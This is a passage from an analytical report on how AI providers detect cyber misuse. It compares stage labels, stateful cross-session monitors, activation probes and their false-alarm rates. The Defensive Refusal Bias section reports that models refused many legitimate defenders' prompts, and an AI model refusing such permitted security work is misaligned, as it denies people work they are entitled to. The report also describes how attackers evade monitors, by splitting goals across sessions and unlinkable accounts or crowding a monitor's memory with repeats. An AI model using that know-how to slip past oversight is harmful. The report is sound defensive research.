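The median number of techniques stayed at 16, and late-stage tactics remained a small share of the total. Lateral movement can't by itself account for the rise of 22.6 percentage points. If the accounts were split evenly between the half-years, with 416 in each, that rise would be about 94 accounts, but only 54 accounts used lateral movement in the whole year.

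A modest rise in scores could have moved many accounts above the medium-risk threshold. If the scores followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, an increase of about six points in the average would be enough to raise the share above the threshold from 33.5% to 56.1%. Because so few accounts were rated High or Critical, the rise in that share was almost entirely a shift from low to medium.

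Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the rise in scores. An investigator who sees more of an operation will find more evidence of intent and consequences, which both earn points, so scores can rise even if attackers behave as before. Newer models could have a similar effect, because the vulnerability part of the score depends on what the model can do. The study doesn't separate these causes. Rescoring accounts from both half-years with the same detection tools and the same amount of evidence would show how much of the rise remained.

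If attackers really are asking for more help inside networks, lateral movement will become a less distinctive marker. Anthropic describes this signal as "already eroding" and expects the software that attackers build around a model to remain a distinctive marker for longer. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic's September report on cases from December 2025 to August 2026, also concludes that sophistication is no longer a reliable sign of who is behind an operation. But Anthropic chose those cases because they were notable, so they can't show how common such behaviour has become.

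### What the study can't measure without innocent accounts

Anthropic had already banned every account in the study, so nobody can use it to calculate a false positive rate, which could easily be the most important number. Calculating that rate would require data on harmless accounts labelled in the same way.

Suppose a provider had the same 832 malicious accounts among a million harmless ones, and flagged every account with a Lateral Movement label. It would catch 54 of the 832, a recall of 6.5%. If one in 1,000 harmless accounts also had that label, the provider would flag 1,000 innocent users, and precision would be about 5%. At one in 10,000, it would flag 100 innocent users, and precision would be about 35%. The study doesn't show which rate is closer to the truth.

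A correlation of 0.27 means that counting techniques is a poor way to rank attackers against each other. The count might still help tell attackers from ordinary users, but the data included no innocent accounts to test this. If a typical harmless account had one or two ATT&CK techniques, an account with 16 would stand out, whether it belonged to a novice or an expert. Defense Evasion was about as common among low-risk attackers as among high-risk ones, but it might also help identify attackers if it is much rarer among ordinary users.

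Even the figure of 16 may not be typical of malicious accounts, because Anthropic selected accounts with detailed records. A user banned after two bad requests would be less likely to qualify than one with months of activity.

### No evidence about order

The study reports which techniques each account used, but not when it used them. An account that moved from malware development to lateral movement would look the same in the published results as one that did the reverse. None of the figures show that an account became more dangerous as its labels advanced.

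The comparison of half-years doesn't show whether individual accounts moved to later stages, because it covers the whole group. If half of the accounts asked only for malware in spring, and a different set of accounts asked for help inside networks in autumn, the group's labels would shift to later stages even though no account had progressed.

The evidence therefore supports watching for late-stage requests more than watching for a sequence of stages. An account whose first request is for help moving through a network could be as urgent as one that spent a month preparing, but a monitor that flags accounts only after Reconnaissance and Resource Development requests might miss it.

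Anthropic could use dated labels for the same accounts to test whether progression through the stages matters. It could compare accounts that moved from preparation to lateral movement with accounts that asked about lateral movement from the start, and see which group more often had real victims. If both groups had them about equally often, the order of the stages would add no information to the label. The test would also need ordinary administrators for comparison.

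### Verizon's comparison with real breaches

Verizon's yearly report on security breaches for 2026 covers 793 of Anthropic's banned accounts over eleven months, before Anthropic added the final month. The median account had 15 techniques, and a few had 40 or 50.

Verizon mainly added a comparison with what happens to victims. Among the techniques that attackers could use to gain initial access, phishing made up 44% of the observations and exploiting software flaws 32%. By contrast, Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report Executive Summary* (2026) puts exploited flaws at 31% of initial access in real breaches and phishing at 16%, the same as the year before.

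| Way in | Share of AI-assisted initial access techniques | Share of breaches |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 44% | 16% |
| Exploiting software flaws | 32% | 31% |

The periods and units differ, so the columns aren't strictly comparable. Still, it seems that attackers ask for a lot of help with phishing and that phishing hasn't become a more common way into companies. Verizon suggests that models may help less experienced groups write English to a basic standard, but that this may not be enough to fool more employees. Models may also have made fraud against individuals more successful, which Verizon's data would not show. The stage a provider labels most often therefore isn't necessarily the one that leads to the most damage.

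Verizon also checked whether attackers were using Claude for unusual techniques by counting how many malicious programs and hacking tools in MITRE's catalogue use each one. The median across 9,897 observations was 55, so attackers were mostly asking for things that other people had already built many times. Less than 2.5% of the observations involved a technique with one known example or none. One of these rare techniques was tampering with a computer's UEFI firmware, the software that starts before the operating system.

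This method can only find rare techniques that ATT&CK already lists, so it can't detect, for example, a new way of having an agent link many familiar techniques together. Anthropic considers such orchestration the most important difference between attackers, and has talked to MITRE about extending ATT&CK.

All of these figures also come from one company's users. Cardiet and colleagues expect some attackers to respond to better safeguards by running open models on their own machines, where no provider can watch them. Attackers who know that a request will get them banned are the most likely to switch, so a fall in late-stage labels at Anthropic could mean either that there were fewer attacks or that the more careful attackers had left.

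## Joining evidence across sessions and accounts

Guru and colleagues labelled whole accounts after Anthropic had banned them. A monitor of live traffic often has much less evidence, because it judges one session at a time. A session is one conversation or agent run, and the model carries nothing from one session to the next.

Suppose the user who may have been setting up backups makes the five requests one at a time, in five sessions. A monitor that checks each session separately then has only one label to work with. It can't count more than one stage or any steps between stages, so it can't detect progression, however accurate its labels are.

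A stateful monitor keeps evidence from earlier sessions or other accounts. Its designers must decide what to keep and which requests belong together. Since 2025, researchers have tested several designs against attacks that spread a harmful goal across ordinary-looking requests.

### A memory for each user

Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) introduced this idea for language models in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, where they tested what they call the first stateful defences to work user by user. The simplest one gives a classifier the user's latest requests (fewer than 100). This works if many of those requests are harmful, but if few are, harmless requests soon push the important ones out of the classifier's input.

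The better version scores every prompt for harmfulness and keeps the 30 highest-scoring ones, however old they are. A language model then classifies the user as harmful or not based on those 30 prompts together. The simulated users had each sent between 10 and 400 prompts.

The researchers measured the result with AUC, the probability that a detector ranks a randomly chosen harmful case above a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing gives 0.5. The memory raised the AUC of Llama-3-70B, a general-purpose model, from 0.71 to 0.86, but raised that of a much smaller safety classifier that they had trained for the task only from 0.76 to 0.79. A memory seems to help most when the model reading it can work out how the prompts fit together.

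The test used questions about biology and computer security, not the steps of an intrusion. Adding many harmless prompts still raised the false positive rate of every classifier. The method also assumes that the provider can trace all of a person's requests to one user.

### Whole histories and selected fragments

A model that reads a user's entire history isn't necessarily the best detector, even though it has the most information. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) compared three detectors on 26 types of attack, each spread over several sessions and tagged with kill-chain stages. The test also included 28 harmless scenarios. Half of these resembled attacks, for example a long run of routine approvals that ended with a request for one more.

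All three detectors used Claude Sonnet 4.6. One judged each session alone, one read the full log at once, and one read up to 50 fragments that a ranking program had selected. In a harder version of the test, each session contained less evidence of an attack.

| Detector | Attacks caught | Attacks caught, harder version | False alarms on harmless look-alikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One session at a time | 26 of 26 | 14 of 26 | 9 of 14 |
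| Full log | 23 of 26 | 13 of 26 | 7 of 14 |
| Selected fragments | 25 of 26 | 19 of 26 | 3 of 14 |

On the harder version of the test, giving a detector the full log worked no better than giving it single sessions. The harmless material probably made the attack harder to pick out. Lack of space wasn't the reason, because every log fitted comfortably within the model's limit. The test is too small to rank the detectors precisely, and Azarafrooz, who works for Intrinsec AI, tried only one family of models.

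Azarafrooz also tried to measure whether each detector flagged an attack before its final stage. In the published results, however, the early-detection score is the same as the score for detection at any time, partly because a correct verdict on a whole scenario counted as catching every part of it. The results therefore show that selecting evidence helps a detector find attacks, but not that it helps find them sooner.

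### Magnet's inventory of components

Isak and Dressman object to ranking messages by how suspicious they look, because nobody knows in advance which ones will matter. A login page may look harmless until the same user obtains a matching email several weeks later. Their detector, Magnet, which they published in August 2026, keeps a record of what each user has obtained:

1. Experts list the components of each attack that worries them. Phishing, for example, might need a form that captures passwords, an email template and hosting instructions.
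2. For each session, a language model reads the assistant's outputs and marks every listed component with 1 if the session produced it and 0 if not.
3. Magnet merges the marks into one inventory per user with a logical OR, so a component counts as obtained if at least one session produced it.
4. Magnet flags the user when the inventory contains a set share of the components of any attack.

If vⱼ is the row of ones and zeros from session j, the inventory after n sessions is

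V = v₁ ∨ v₂ ∨ … ∨ vₙ

where ∨ means OR. The share in step 4 is the share-of-components measure described earlier.

Suppose a phishing list has four components: a copied login page, a form that stores passwords, an email and hosting instructions. The provider sets the threshold at 75%. The digits in the table stand for the components in that order.

| Session | What it produced | Marks | Inventory | Share |
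|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A copy of a company's login page | 1000 | 1000 | 25% |
| 2 | A holiday itinerary | 0000 | 1000 | 25% |
| 3 | A tidier version of the page | 1000 | 1000 | 25% |
| 4 | A password-reset email | 0010 | 1010 | 50% |
| 5 | Instructions for hosting the page | 0001 | 1011 | 75%, so Magnet flags the user |

The holiday itinerary and the second version of the page add nothing to the inventory. The order of the sessions doesn't matter, because the same five sessions in reverse would produce the same inventory. Magnet therefore doesn't need to rank ATT&CK's tactics, and progression means that the share of parts the user has went up. An analyst who receives the flag is also told why, and can check that this user has three of the four parts of a phishing kit.

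### What the Magnet experiment found

Isak and Dressman tested Magnet and two other detectors on 336 scenarios. They took the harmless scenarios from public ChatGPT conversations and from failed attempts at attacks. One of the other detectors classified each session separately. The second, which they modelled on Azarafrooz's work, reduced each user's history to the 20 messages closest to known kinds of attack and classified those messages together. All three detectors used the same language model.

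The F1 score combines precision P and recall R into one number, 2PR / (P + R), which is high only if both are high. Magnet's precision in the table is calculated from its published recall and F1 score.

| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single sessions | 96.2% | 44.6% | 61.0% |
| Compressed history | 94.5% | 72.0% | 81.8% |
| Magnet | About 95% | 75.0% | 84.0% |

These percentages fit an even split of 168 attacks and 168 harmless scenarios. If that was the split, the single-session detector caught 75 attacks, compressed history caught 121 and Magnet caught 126. Almost all of the improvement came from having any memory of earlier sessions. The five extra attacks Magnet caught are weak evidence that an inventory of components works better than a compressed history.

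Isak and Dressman also tested histories with many copies of the same messages, which can crowd other evidence out of a limited memory. With 25 copies, compressed history's recall fell from 59% to 43%, while Magnet's fell from 73% to 66%. In principle, repetition should affect the inventory less, because a repeated component adds nothing to it. But the measurements are noisy. With 15 copies, compressed history had a recall of 71% and Magnet 62%.

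Precision would be much lower in real traffic, where attackers are rare. Magnet was tested on equal numbers of attack and harmless scenarios, and it flagged six of the 168 harmless ones, or about 3.6%. At the same rates, Magnet would catch 15 of the 20 attackers at the invented provider with 10,000 accounts, but it would also flag about 356 innocent accounts, so its precision would be about 4%.

False alarms could be even more common among long-standing users, because a component never leaves the inventory. Suppose the model wrongly and independently marks each of the four phishing components in 1% of harmless sessions. After n sessions, the chance that a given component has been wrongly added is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is about 10% after ten sessions and 63% after 100. At the 75% threshold, Magnet would flag about 0.3% of innocent users after ten sessions and 53% after 100.

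Isak and Dressman added harmless sessions to the attack scenarios, and the F1 scores changed little. That test doesn't cover an innocent person with years of history. A provider could let old labels expire, as with the decayed stage counts described earlier, but that would also help an attacker who waits between stages.

The experiment covered only two kinds of harm, phishing and making an incendiary device, so it provides little evidence about intrusions into company networks. It also relied on the assumption that each attacker used a single user ID. Isak and Dressman suggest that payment details, device fingerprints, login tokens or internet addresses could link accounts, but they didn't test any of these.

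### Joining requests from many accounts

If an attacker uses several accounts, Magnet creates a separate, incomplete inventory for each one. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, instead group requests by their content, whichever account they come from. Their monitor, from May 2026, checks each request as it arrives:

1. An ordinary monitor reads the request and the conversation so far, and gives them a suspicion score between 0 and 1.
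2. An embedding model turns the same text into a list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar numbers.
3. The system adds the request to the closest cluster of earlier requests, or starts a new cluster if none is close enough.
4. A language model reviews the cluster's most suspicious requests together, but only if the new request has a high score or the cluster has built up enough evidence.

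The system adds up the k highest scores in a cluster, and the language model reviews the cluster if the total exceeds a threshold. Suppose k is 3 and the threshold is 1.5. If three accounts make similar requests that score 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5, the total is 1.6, so the language model reviews them. A monitor that acted only on individual scores above 0.8 would let all three through.

The reviewing model is instructed to treat related offensive steps in different sessions as stronger evidence than repetition within one session. It can then allow or refuse the new request. About 99% of requests have almost no extra delay, because the system compares them with a limited number of clusters and seldom calls the reviewing model.

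Brown and colleagues hid attacks on security exercises among harmless conversations from coding agents and web chats. They counted an attack as caught if the monitor refused at least one of its harmful requests. The false positive rate is the share of harmless conversations in which the monitor refused any request.

| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Recall | False positive rate |
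|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Ordinary | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Stateful | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | Ordinary | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Stateful | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Ordinary | 85.0% | 9.01% |
| 100 | Stateful | 85.0% | 4.30% |

At 100 to 1, the stateful monitor reached 85% recall with fewer than half as many false alarms as the ordinary one. A provider might still find this too many, because at a false-alarm rate of 1.47% the monitor would interrupt about 400 of 27,200 harmless conversations.

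Brown and colleagues report that the advantage persists but narrows as harmless traffic grows. This is probably because more harmless requests end up in the same clusters as the attack. The invented provider has about 500 harmless accounts for every attacker, and a real one might have far more, so the results at 100 to 1 may be optimistic. The harmless traffic was also mostly ordinary programming and web use, and security professionals would probably set off more false alarms.

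### How early the alarm comes

Brown and colleagues also measured time to detection, the number of turns an attacker takes before the monitor refuses a harmful one. In one comparison at 100 to 1, the 99th percentile was 25.4 harmful steps for the stateful monitor and 37.2 for the ordinary one. Part of that gap comes from missed attacks, which count at their full length. The stateful monitor caught 85.0% of attacks, and the ordinary one caught 68.3%.

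The number of steps taken before detection doesn't measure how much harm was possible by then, so the researchers also labelled how far each attack had got, using stages from a survey of ATT&CK. The ordinary monitor typically caught attacks confined to one conversation while the attacker was still gaining access, but an attack spread over several accounts could get through nearly the whole exploit before that monitor reacted. The stateful monitor caught misuse before it reached the most harmful stages.

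Here the researchers used the stage labels to measure the monitor's performance, not as evidence for the monitor. They already knew which requests belonged to an attack, so the labels are much easier to trust than labels on live traffic, where someone has to decide whether a user is an administrator or an intruder. A provider could use stage labels the same way after an investigation, to work out how far an attacker got before its monitor detected the attack.

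An alarm can also come too early, when hardly any evidence justifies it. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) counts a monitor's first flag as well timed only if it comes between the agent's first harmful commitment and the action that completes the goal. In the paper's split tasks, this window was typically ten messages long. Monitors that judged the agent's actions separated harmful from harmless conversations well, with an AUC of 0.95, but all 17 monitor set-ups were poor at placing the first flag inside the window.

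Pramod and colleagues tested single conversations. Timing is likely to be harder when the evidence is spread across several accounts, because the monitor also has to link those accounts.

### Learning from testers

Six testers with full access to the design of Brown and colleagues' monitor spent two months trying to defeat it, using 1,159 user IDs. They found two weaknesses in its memory. Parts of one attack could end up in neighbouring clusters, which delayed the review, and ambiguous requests could stay in a cluster too long and cause false alarms. In response, the researchers let the monitor consult several related clusters and removed duplicates from the stored evidence.

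The monitor also helped detect jailbreaks, prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards. Testers reused variations of the same jailbreak under different user IDs, and the monitor flagged them more often as related examples accumulated in other sessions. Lengthening a single conversation did not produce the same continued improvement. Evidence from separate sessions can therefore reveal a repeated method even if nobody is moving through the stages of an attack.

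### Traffic without user information

*TwinGate* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses no account information and assumes that everyone's requests arrive in one anonymous stream. It has two encoders, models that turn text into lists of numbers.

The first encoder compares the literal meaning of a new request with that of earlier ones. If it finds a near-duplicate, TwinGate repeats the decision it made for the earlier request. Otherwise, the second encoder compares the request's likely purpose with those of earlier requests, and TwinGate blocks the new request if any match is close enough. The researchers trained this encoder to place parts of the same harmful goal close together even when they are worded very differently. They used harmless requests only as examples to push away from the harmful ones, so the encoder was not trained to group harmless requests with each other.

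TwinGate blocked at least one request for about 77% of harmful goals, and it blocked fewer than 0.2% of harmless requests. On average, the first block came at request 2.65, after the attacker had received one or two answers. Waiting for three matches instead of one would have delayed the first block to request 4.11 on average and reduced the share of harmful goals it caught to 51%.

A false positive rate of 0.2% sounds far better than the rates for the other two systems, but the three rates count different things.

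| System | What it joins | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnet | Sessions under one user ID | 75% of attacks | About 3.6% of harmless scenarios |
| Monitor by Brown and colleagues, at 100 to 1 | Similar requests from any account | 65.8% of attacks | 1.47% of harmless conversations |
| TwinGate | Requests with a similar purpose, without account data | About 77% of harmful goals | Under 0.2% of harmless requests |

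At a false-positive rate of 0.2%, a person who makes 500 harmless requests can expect one block. TwinGate may also block someone because a stranger asked for something similar, which would be hard to explain to the person blocked.

*Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) retested TwinGate and an adapted version of the monitor by Brown and colleagues on identities that the provider couldn't link. Neither stopped the attacks while keeping false blocks within strict limits. The paper concludes that a provider needs reliable ways to link accounts or must make new identities costly.

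Linking accounts can also create false evidence. Suppose three colleagues share an office IP address. One asks for a login page, another for a password-reset email and the third for hosting instructions. If the provider treats the address as one user, their combined requests would look like most of a phishing kit. A shared payment card is usually better evidence that accounts belong together, although a company may pay for hundreds of employees with one card. Intelligence from outside the provider can be better still, as when OpenAI traced SweetSpecter's accounts.

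A provider should store the reason for each link between sessions or accounts, along with the link's strength. An analyst who sees that an inventory combines the activity of three people from one office can then separate it.

### Component lists and stage labels

Component lists and stage labels can give opposite results for the same account. The table compares three invented accounts, using the four-part phishing list.

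| Account | Distinct ATT&CK tactics | Phishing components |
|---|---|---|
| A user who obtains a copied login page, an email and hosting instructions | 1 (Resource Development) | 3 of 4 |
| The user who may be setting up backups | 5 | 0 of 4 |
| An intruder whose method is on nobody's list | 4 | 0 of 4 |

The first user has most of what they need for a phishing attack, but the stage labels show no progress because everything they obtained falls under Resource Development. Stage labels alone can't reliably distinguish the other two accounts, but they give an analyst a reason to look at the intruder, which the component list doesn't.

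A list describes one attack exactly, so it works best for attacks that experts already understand well. Isak and Dressman compare it to signature-based detection, where security software looks for known features of particular threats. They leave the automatic discovery of new lists to future work. Stage labels apply to a much wider range of attacks because almost any intrusion involves some of ATT&CK's tactics, but a label such as Resource Development is too broad to show what a user can now do. Narayan and colleagues' sequence model has the same limitation, since a jump between stages doesn't show which parts of an attack the user has.

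A list's accuracy also depends on how narrowly its components are defined. A web developer who builds an ordinary password-reset feature needs a login page, an email and somewhere to host them. The developer matches three of the four components if one is defined as "login page", but probably only two if it is defined as "copy of another organisation's login page". Narrower definitions reduce false alarms, but they also make a slightly different attack easier to miss.

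Both methods miss whatever the user obtains elsewhere. If an attacker writes the email by hand and already has a server, only two of the four phishing components can appear in the inventory. A 75% threshold would never flag that user, and lowering it to 50% would flag many more innocent people.

A provider could combine the two methods by recording an ATT&CK technique for each component wherever one fits. It could then use the component lists to detect known attacks, and the tactics those techniques belong to would help analysts find accounts that match no list. When an investigation confirmed a new kind of attack, experts could add its components to the lists and search the stored records for other users who had obtained them. Nobody has yet shown that the stage labels would improve such a system, and none of the detectors in these experiments used them as evidence. The first test should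 be whether adding them to an inventory like Magnet's catches more attacks at the same false positive rate.

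## Requests that defenders and attackers both make

Companies hire penetration testers to break into their networks and report how they did it. A tester working for a hospital might make the same five requests to a model as the person who may be setting up backups, from a list of public subdomains to a way to upload a folder to an outside server. All five labels, from Reconnaissance to Exfiltration, would be correct whether the requests came from the tester or from a criminal attacking the hospital.

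Dual-use requests serve legitimate and malicious work equally well. A provider can assign one the wrong stage, for example by labelling a request for a script that copies a program to many machines as Exfiltration instead of Lateral Movement. It can also assign the right stage but misjudge the user, by mistaking a security tester for a criminal or the reverse.

More accurate labelling reduces mistakes about the stage, but it doesn't help the provider tell testers from criminals. Suppose 50 testers and five criminals all make these five requests, and the provider labels every request correctly. If it flags all 55 accounts for moving through five stages, it will be wrong about 50 of them. Testers may even produce the clearest progressions, because some deliberately work through ATT&CK to imitate a known group. MITRE created ATT&CK for this kind of exercise.

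### How well people and models assign techniques

Nobody appears to have published a figure for how accurately people or models assign ATT&CK labels to prompts. The closest measurements are of how accurately they label threat reports, in which analysts describe past attacks, and commands that intruders typed.

Researchers often measure agreement between two people with Cohen's kappa, which allows for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

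κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of cases on which the two people agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Suppose two analysts read 100 sentences, and each marks ten of them as describing Remote Services. Only seven of the ten are the same, but the analysts agree on 94 sentences because there are 87 that neither marked. Chance would produce 82% agreement, so κ = (0.94 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.67.

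That is close to what researchers find in practice. In *Evaluating Open-Source LLMs for Multi-Label ATT&CK Technique Classification on CTI Reports* (2026), people who labelled detailed incident reports agreed with a kappa of 0.68 across 114 techniques. In *CTI2TTP* (2026), annotators labelled single sentences from threat reports and reached 0.76 on one dataset and more than 0.70 on another. Both studies used careful labelling procedures, and the texts were written to explain an attack. Prompts usually explain much less, so people probably agree less when labelling them.

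Models make mistakes at a similar rate. *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights* (2026) tested AI agents that study an attack campaign, write a rule to detect it, and tag the rule with ATT&CK techniques. One openly available model, Mistral-Large-4, had a precision of 0.79 and a recall of 0.82, so about one in five of its tags was wrong and it missed nearly one in five of the expected techniques. The scoring was generous in accepting tags with the wrong ID if they matched an expected technique.

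Commands are closer than reports to what an AI provider sees. *SoK: Honeypots & LLMs, More Than the Sum of Their Parts?* (2025) surveys work on honeypots, decoy computers that researchers set up for intruders to attack. One model, LogPrécis, assigned tactics to intruders' commands with more than 90% accuracy, while GPT-4 assigned techniques to logs with 72% accuracy. Tactics are easier to assign than techniques, which may explain some of the difference. Labelling is also easier on a honeypot than it would be for a provider, because ordinary users have no reason to log in to one and the labeller rarely has to recognise innocent activity.

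*A Graph-Based Approach for Mapping Kernel-Level Telemetry to MITRE ATT&CK* (2026) reports that long sequences of commands are often easier to match to a technique than short ones, and that sub-techniques are harder to tell apart than techniques. A single prompt is about the shortest possible sequence, which is another reason to let the labeller read the earlier conversation.

*Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* (2026) is the closest work on real prompts. It used a language model to search 1.7 million chatbot prompts for ones about security or privacy, then sorted the 14,727 it found into nine categories, none of which is an attack stage. Of 500 rejected prompts that the researchers checked, 48 (9.6%) did concern security or privacy. A stage labeller must make a similar decision before it chooses a tactic, and it will give no label to a request that looks unrelated to security.

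A provider could measure its labeller's accuracy with fairly little work. Two analysts could independently label the same few hundred prompts, and the provider could compare the labeller's output with both sets of labels. The sample should include plenty of harmless prompts, since a labeller that never assigns "none" would otherwise score well.

### How labelling mistakes add up

A single wrong label matters little if an analyst reads the request, but detecting an attack's progression depends on several labels. If each label is right with probability p and mistakes are independent, all n labels are right with probability pⁿ.

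| Accuracy per label | Three labels all right | Five labels all right | Ten labels all right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 51% | 33% | 11% |
| 90% | 73% | 59% | 35% |
| 95% | 86% | 77% | 60% |

At 80% accuracy per label, a provider would label all five of the tester's requests correctly only about one time in three. To get all five right nine times in ten, it would need 98% accuracy.

Some labelling mistakes don't matter if a provider tracks only tactics. *Evaluating Open-Source LLMs for Multi-Label ATT&CK Technique Classification on CTI Reports* cites a finding by Haque and colleagues that when language models choose the wrong technique, it belongs to the same tactic as the right one a third of the time. If 80% of a provider's technique labels were right and a third of the wrong ones had the right tactic, about 87% of its tactic labels would be right, and it would get five tactics in a row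 right about half the time.

Labelling mistakes can also make a user appear to move between attack stages when they haven't. If a network engineer asks five questions that all belong under Discovery, and each label has an 80% chance of being correct, there is a 67% chance that at least one question will be assigned to another stage. With 20 such questions, the chance is 99%.

The provider could wait until a stage has appeared twice before counting it. If labelling mistakes were spread evenly over the other 14 tactics, the chance of counting a false stage after five of the engineer's questions would fall from 67% to about 3%. But the hospital tester made only one request per stage, so the provider would count no stages for the tester or for a criminal who made the same requests.

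Real mistakes are also unlikely to be evenly spread or independent. A labeller that confuses Collection with Exfiltration will probably do so repeatedly, and two wrong labels that agree would satisfy the rule.

### Reflection AI's misuse probe

A detector could estimate whether a request is harmful without labelling its stage. This would avoid mistakes about the stage, but the detector would still have to judge whether the user is an attacker or a defender.

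*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, by Alfano, Stein and colleagues at Reflection AI (2026), describes such a detector, the Iris Cyber Probe. The probe is a small classifier that reads the activations of Reflection AI's language model, Beam. Activations are the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text. After each token (a word or part of a word), the probe updates its memory of the conversation and outputs a harm score between 0 and 1. It raises an alert if the score passes a threshold.

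The researchers compared it with two other probes and with three language models that read the text itself. For each detector, they set a strict threshold that flagged at most 1% of harmless conversations in Reflection AI's own validation data, and a looser one that flagged at most 5%.

They then tried the detectors on requests from CyberSecEval, a set of security tests from Meta. They used 1,000 harmful requests about ATT&CK techniques and 750 harmless requests about cybersecurity.

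| Detector | Harmful requests caught, stricter | Harmless requests flagged, stricter | Harmful requests caught, looser | Harmless requests flagged, looser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris Cyber Probe | 67.6% | 2.00% | 78.7% | 5.73% |
| MLP probe (no memory) | 66.7% | 2.13% | 74.6% | 3.73% |
| Attention probe | 71.2% | 2.40% | 81.1% | 6.27% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 62.2% | 0.27% | 76.7% | 3.33% |
| Kimi K3 | 57.6% | 0.13% | 75.5% | 2.93% |
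| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 52.7% | 0.13% | 74.8% | 2.27% |

All six missed about a fifth or more of the harmful requests, even at the looser setting. The language models caught more harmful requests for a given number of false alarms. DeepSeek at its looser setting flagged 17 of the 750 harmless requests and caught 74.8% of the harmful ones, while the Iris probe at its stricter setting flagged 15 and caught 67.6%.

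The Iris probe did best on long agent sessions, which it was designed for. At the looser setting it caught 93.1% of harmful passages in Reflection AI's main test, and Kimi K3 caught 72.7%. The probe also needs much less computation, because it reuses work Beam has already done.

### False alarms on security work

Alfano and colleagues also ran the detectors on 3,217 harmless coding sessions from real users. False alarms were rare.

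| Detector | Sessions flagged, stricter | Sessions flagged, looser |
|---|---|---|
| Iris Cyber Probe | 0.09% | 0.56% |
| MLP probe (no memory) | 0.03% | 0.65% |
| Attention probe | 0.06% | 1.62% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 0% | 0.03% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0% | 0.09% |

The probes ran on every token, while the language models gave each session one score (or the highest of several for very long sessions), so the two groups aren't strictly comparable.

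At the same setting, the Iris probe flagged 0.56% of ordinary coding sessions and 5.73% of harmless security requests. The rate for security requests was about ten times as high, even though a long session gives the probe many more chances to raise a false alarm than a single request does. A provider that measured its false positive rate on ordinary programmers would badly underestimate how often it flags security professionals.

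Even the CyberSecEval result probably understates how hard dual-use requests are to classify, because its harmful and harmless requests are worded differently. If an administrator and an attacker type exactly the same request in a new conversation, any detector that uses only the conversation must give both the same score.

In one of Reflection AI's examples, a synthetic conversation, the user asks an agent to overwrite a billing database with random data and describes the job as routine work to shut down a system. The Iris probe raised an alert, but Kimi K3 didn't. Reflection AI labels the request harmful, but an administrator retiring an old billing system could ask for much the same thing.

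A language model acting as a judge produced those labels for the agent sessions by working through a series of questions about Reflection AI's rules. When an answer was uncertain, the model could follow both possibilities. If they led to different verdicts, the passage was left unlabelled and excluded from the evaluation. This removed some of the hardest cases from the test, but only 89 of 28,977 requests, or about 0.3%.

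The ambiguous requests that did get a label are a bigger worry. The judge gave a definite verdict on 99.7% of requests, but probably more than 0.3% were ambiguous. The researchers reviewed passages from otherwise harmful conversations that the probe had flagged and the judge had labelled harmless, and many seemed harmful to them. The probe's score on such passages therefore measures how well it agrees with the judge's labels, which may be wrong.

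### Five thousand flags for eighty attackers

Suppose attackers run 100 of a provider's million accounts, and the provider's detector flags 80% of attacker accounts and 0.5% of innocent ones. These rates are roughly what the Iris probe achieved at its looser setting on harmful requests and harmless coding sessions, respectively. The detector would flag 80 attacker accounts and about 5,000 innocent ones, so only about 1.6% of the flagged accounts would belong to attackers.

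The same result follows from Bayes' rule in terms of odds:

odds after a flag = odds before × (recall / false positive rate)

Before a flag, the odds that an account belongs to an attacker are 1 to 9,999. A flag multiplies those odds by 160 (a recall of 0.8 divided by a false positive rate of 0.005). That is strong evidence by most standards, but the odds are still only about 1 to 62. For half of the flags to be right at the same recall, the false positive rate would have to be about 0.008%.

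Security professionals would get a disproportionate share of the false alarms. If they held 1% of a million accounts and the detector flagged 5.7% of those professionals, they would make up about 570 of the innocent users it flagged, or roughly a tenth.

These figures are for a harm detector. Nobody can do the same calculation for stage labels yet, because Guru and colleagues studied only banned accounts.

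Instead of banning everyone it flags, a provider can use labels to decide which accounts an analyst should look at first, and combine them with other evidence. Suppose half of the attackers' accounts share a payment card or server with a known criminal group, but only 0.5% of the innocent accounts do. Among the flagged accounts, 40 attackers and 25 innocent users would have such a link. About 62% of those 65 accounts would belong to attackers, compared with 1.6% of all flagged accounts. This works only if the link is largely independent of the original flag.

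A particular weakness of stage labels is that penetration testers will come near the top when a provider ranks accounts this way. Suppose the first 100 accounts on the list are 20 attackers, 60 testers and 20 other innocent users. If the provider already knew that 50 of the testers were genuine and moved them down the list, 20 of the remaining 50 accounts would belong to attackers, raising the analyst's success rate from 20% to 40%.

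### When users say they have permission

Anyone can claim to have permission to test a system, so simply asking users is not a reliable way to recognise testers. Some models even seem to treat the claim as suspicious.

In *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026), Campbell, Kale and colleagues collected 2,390 prompts, all from defenders, in a US competition where student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. Three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of the prompts, with vague or evasive answers counted as refusals.

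| Prompts | Share refused |
|---|---|
| Without words such as "exploit" or "payload" | 11.2% |
| With such words | 30.5% |
| Without a statement of permission | 11.6% |
| With a statement of permission, such as "I'm on the blue team" | 21.8% |
| With both such words and a statement of permission | 50.0% |

Users may have mentioned permission more often when they asked for something sensitive, which would explain part of the difference. The researchers therefore removed the statements of permission and tried the same tasks again, and the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. Some of that fall may be chance, because they describe rephrasing prompts that a model had already refused, and a model may answer on a second attempt even if the prompt is unchanged.

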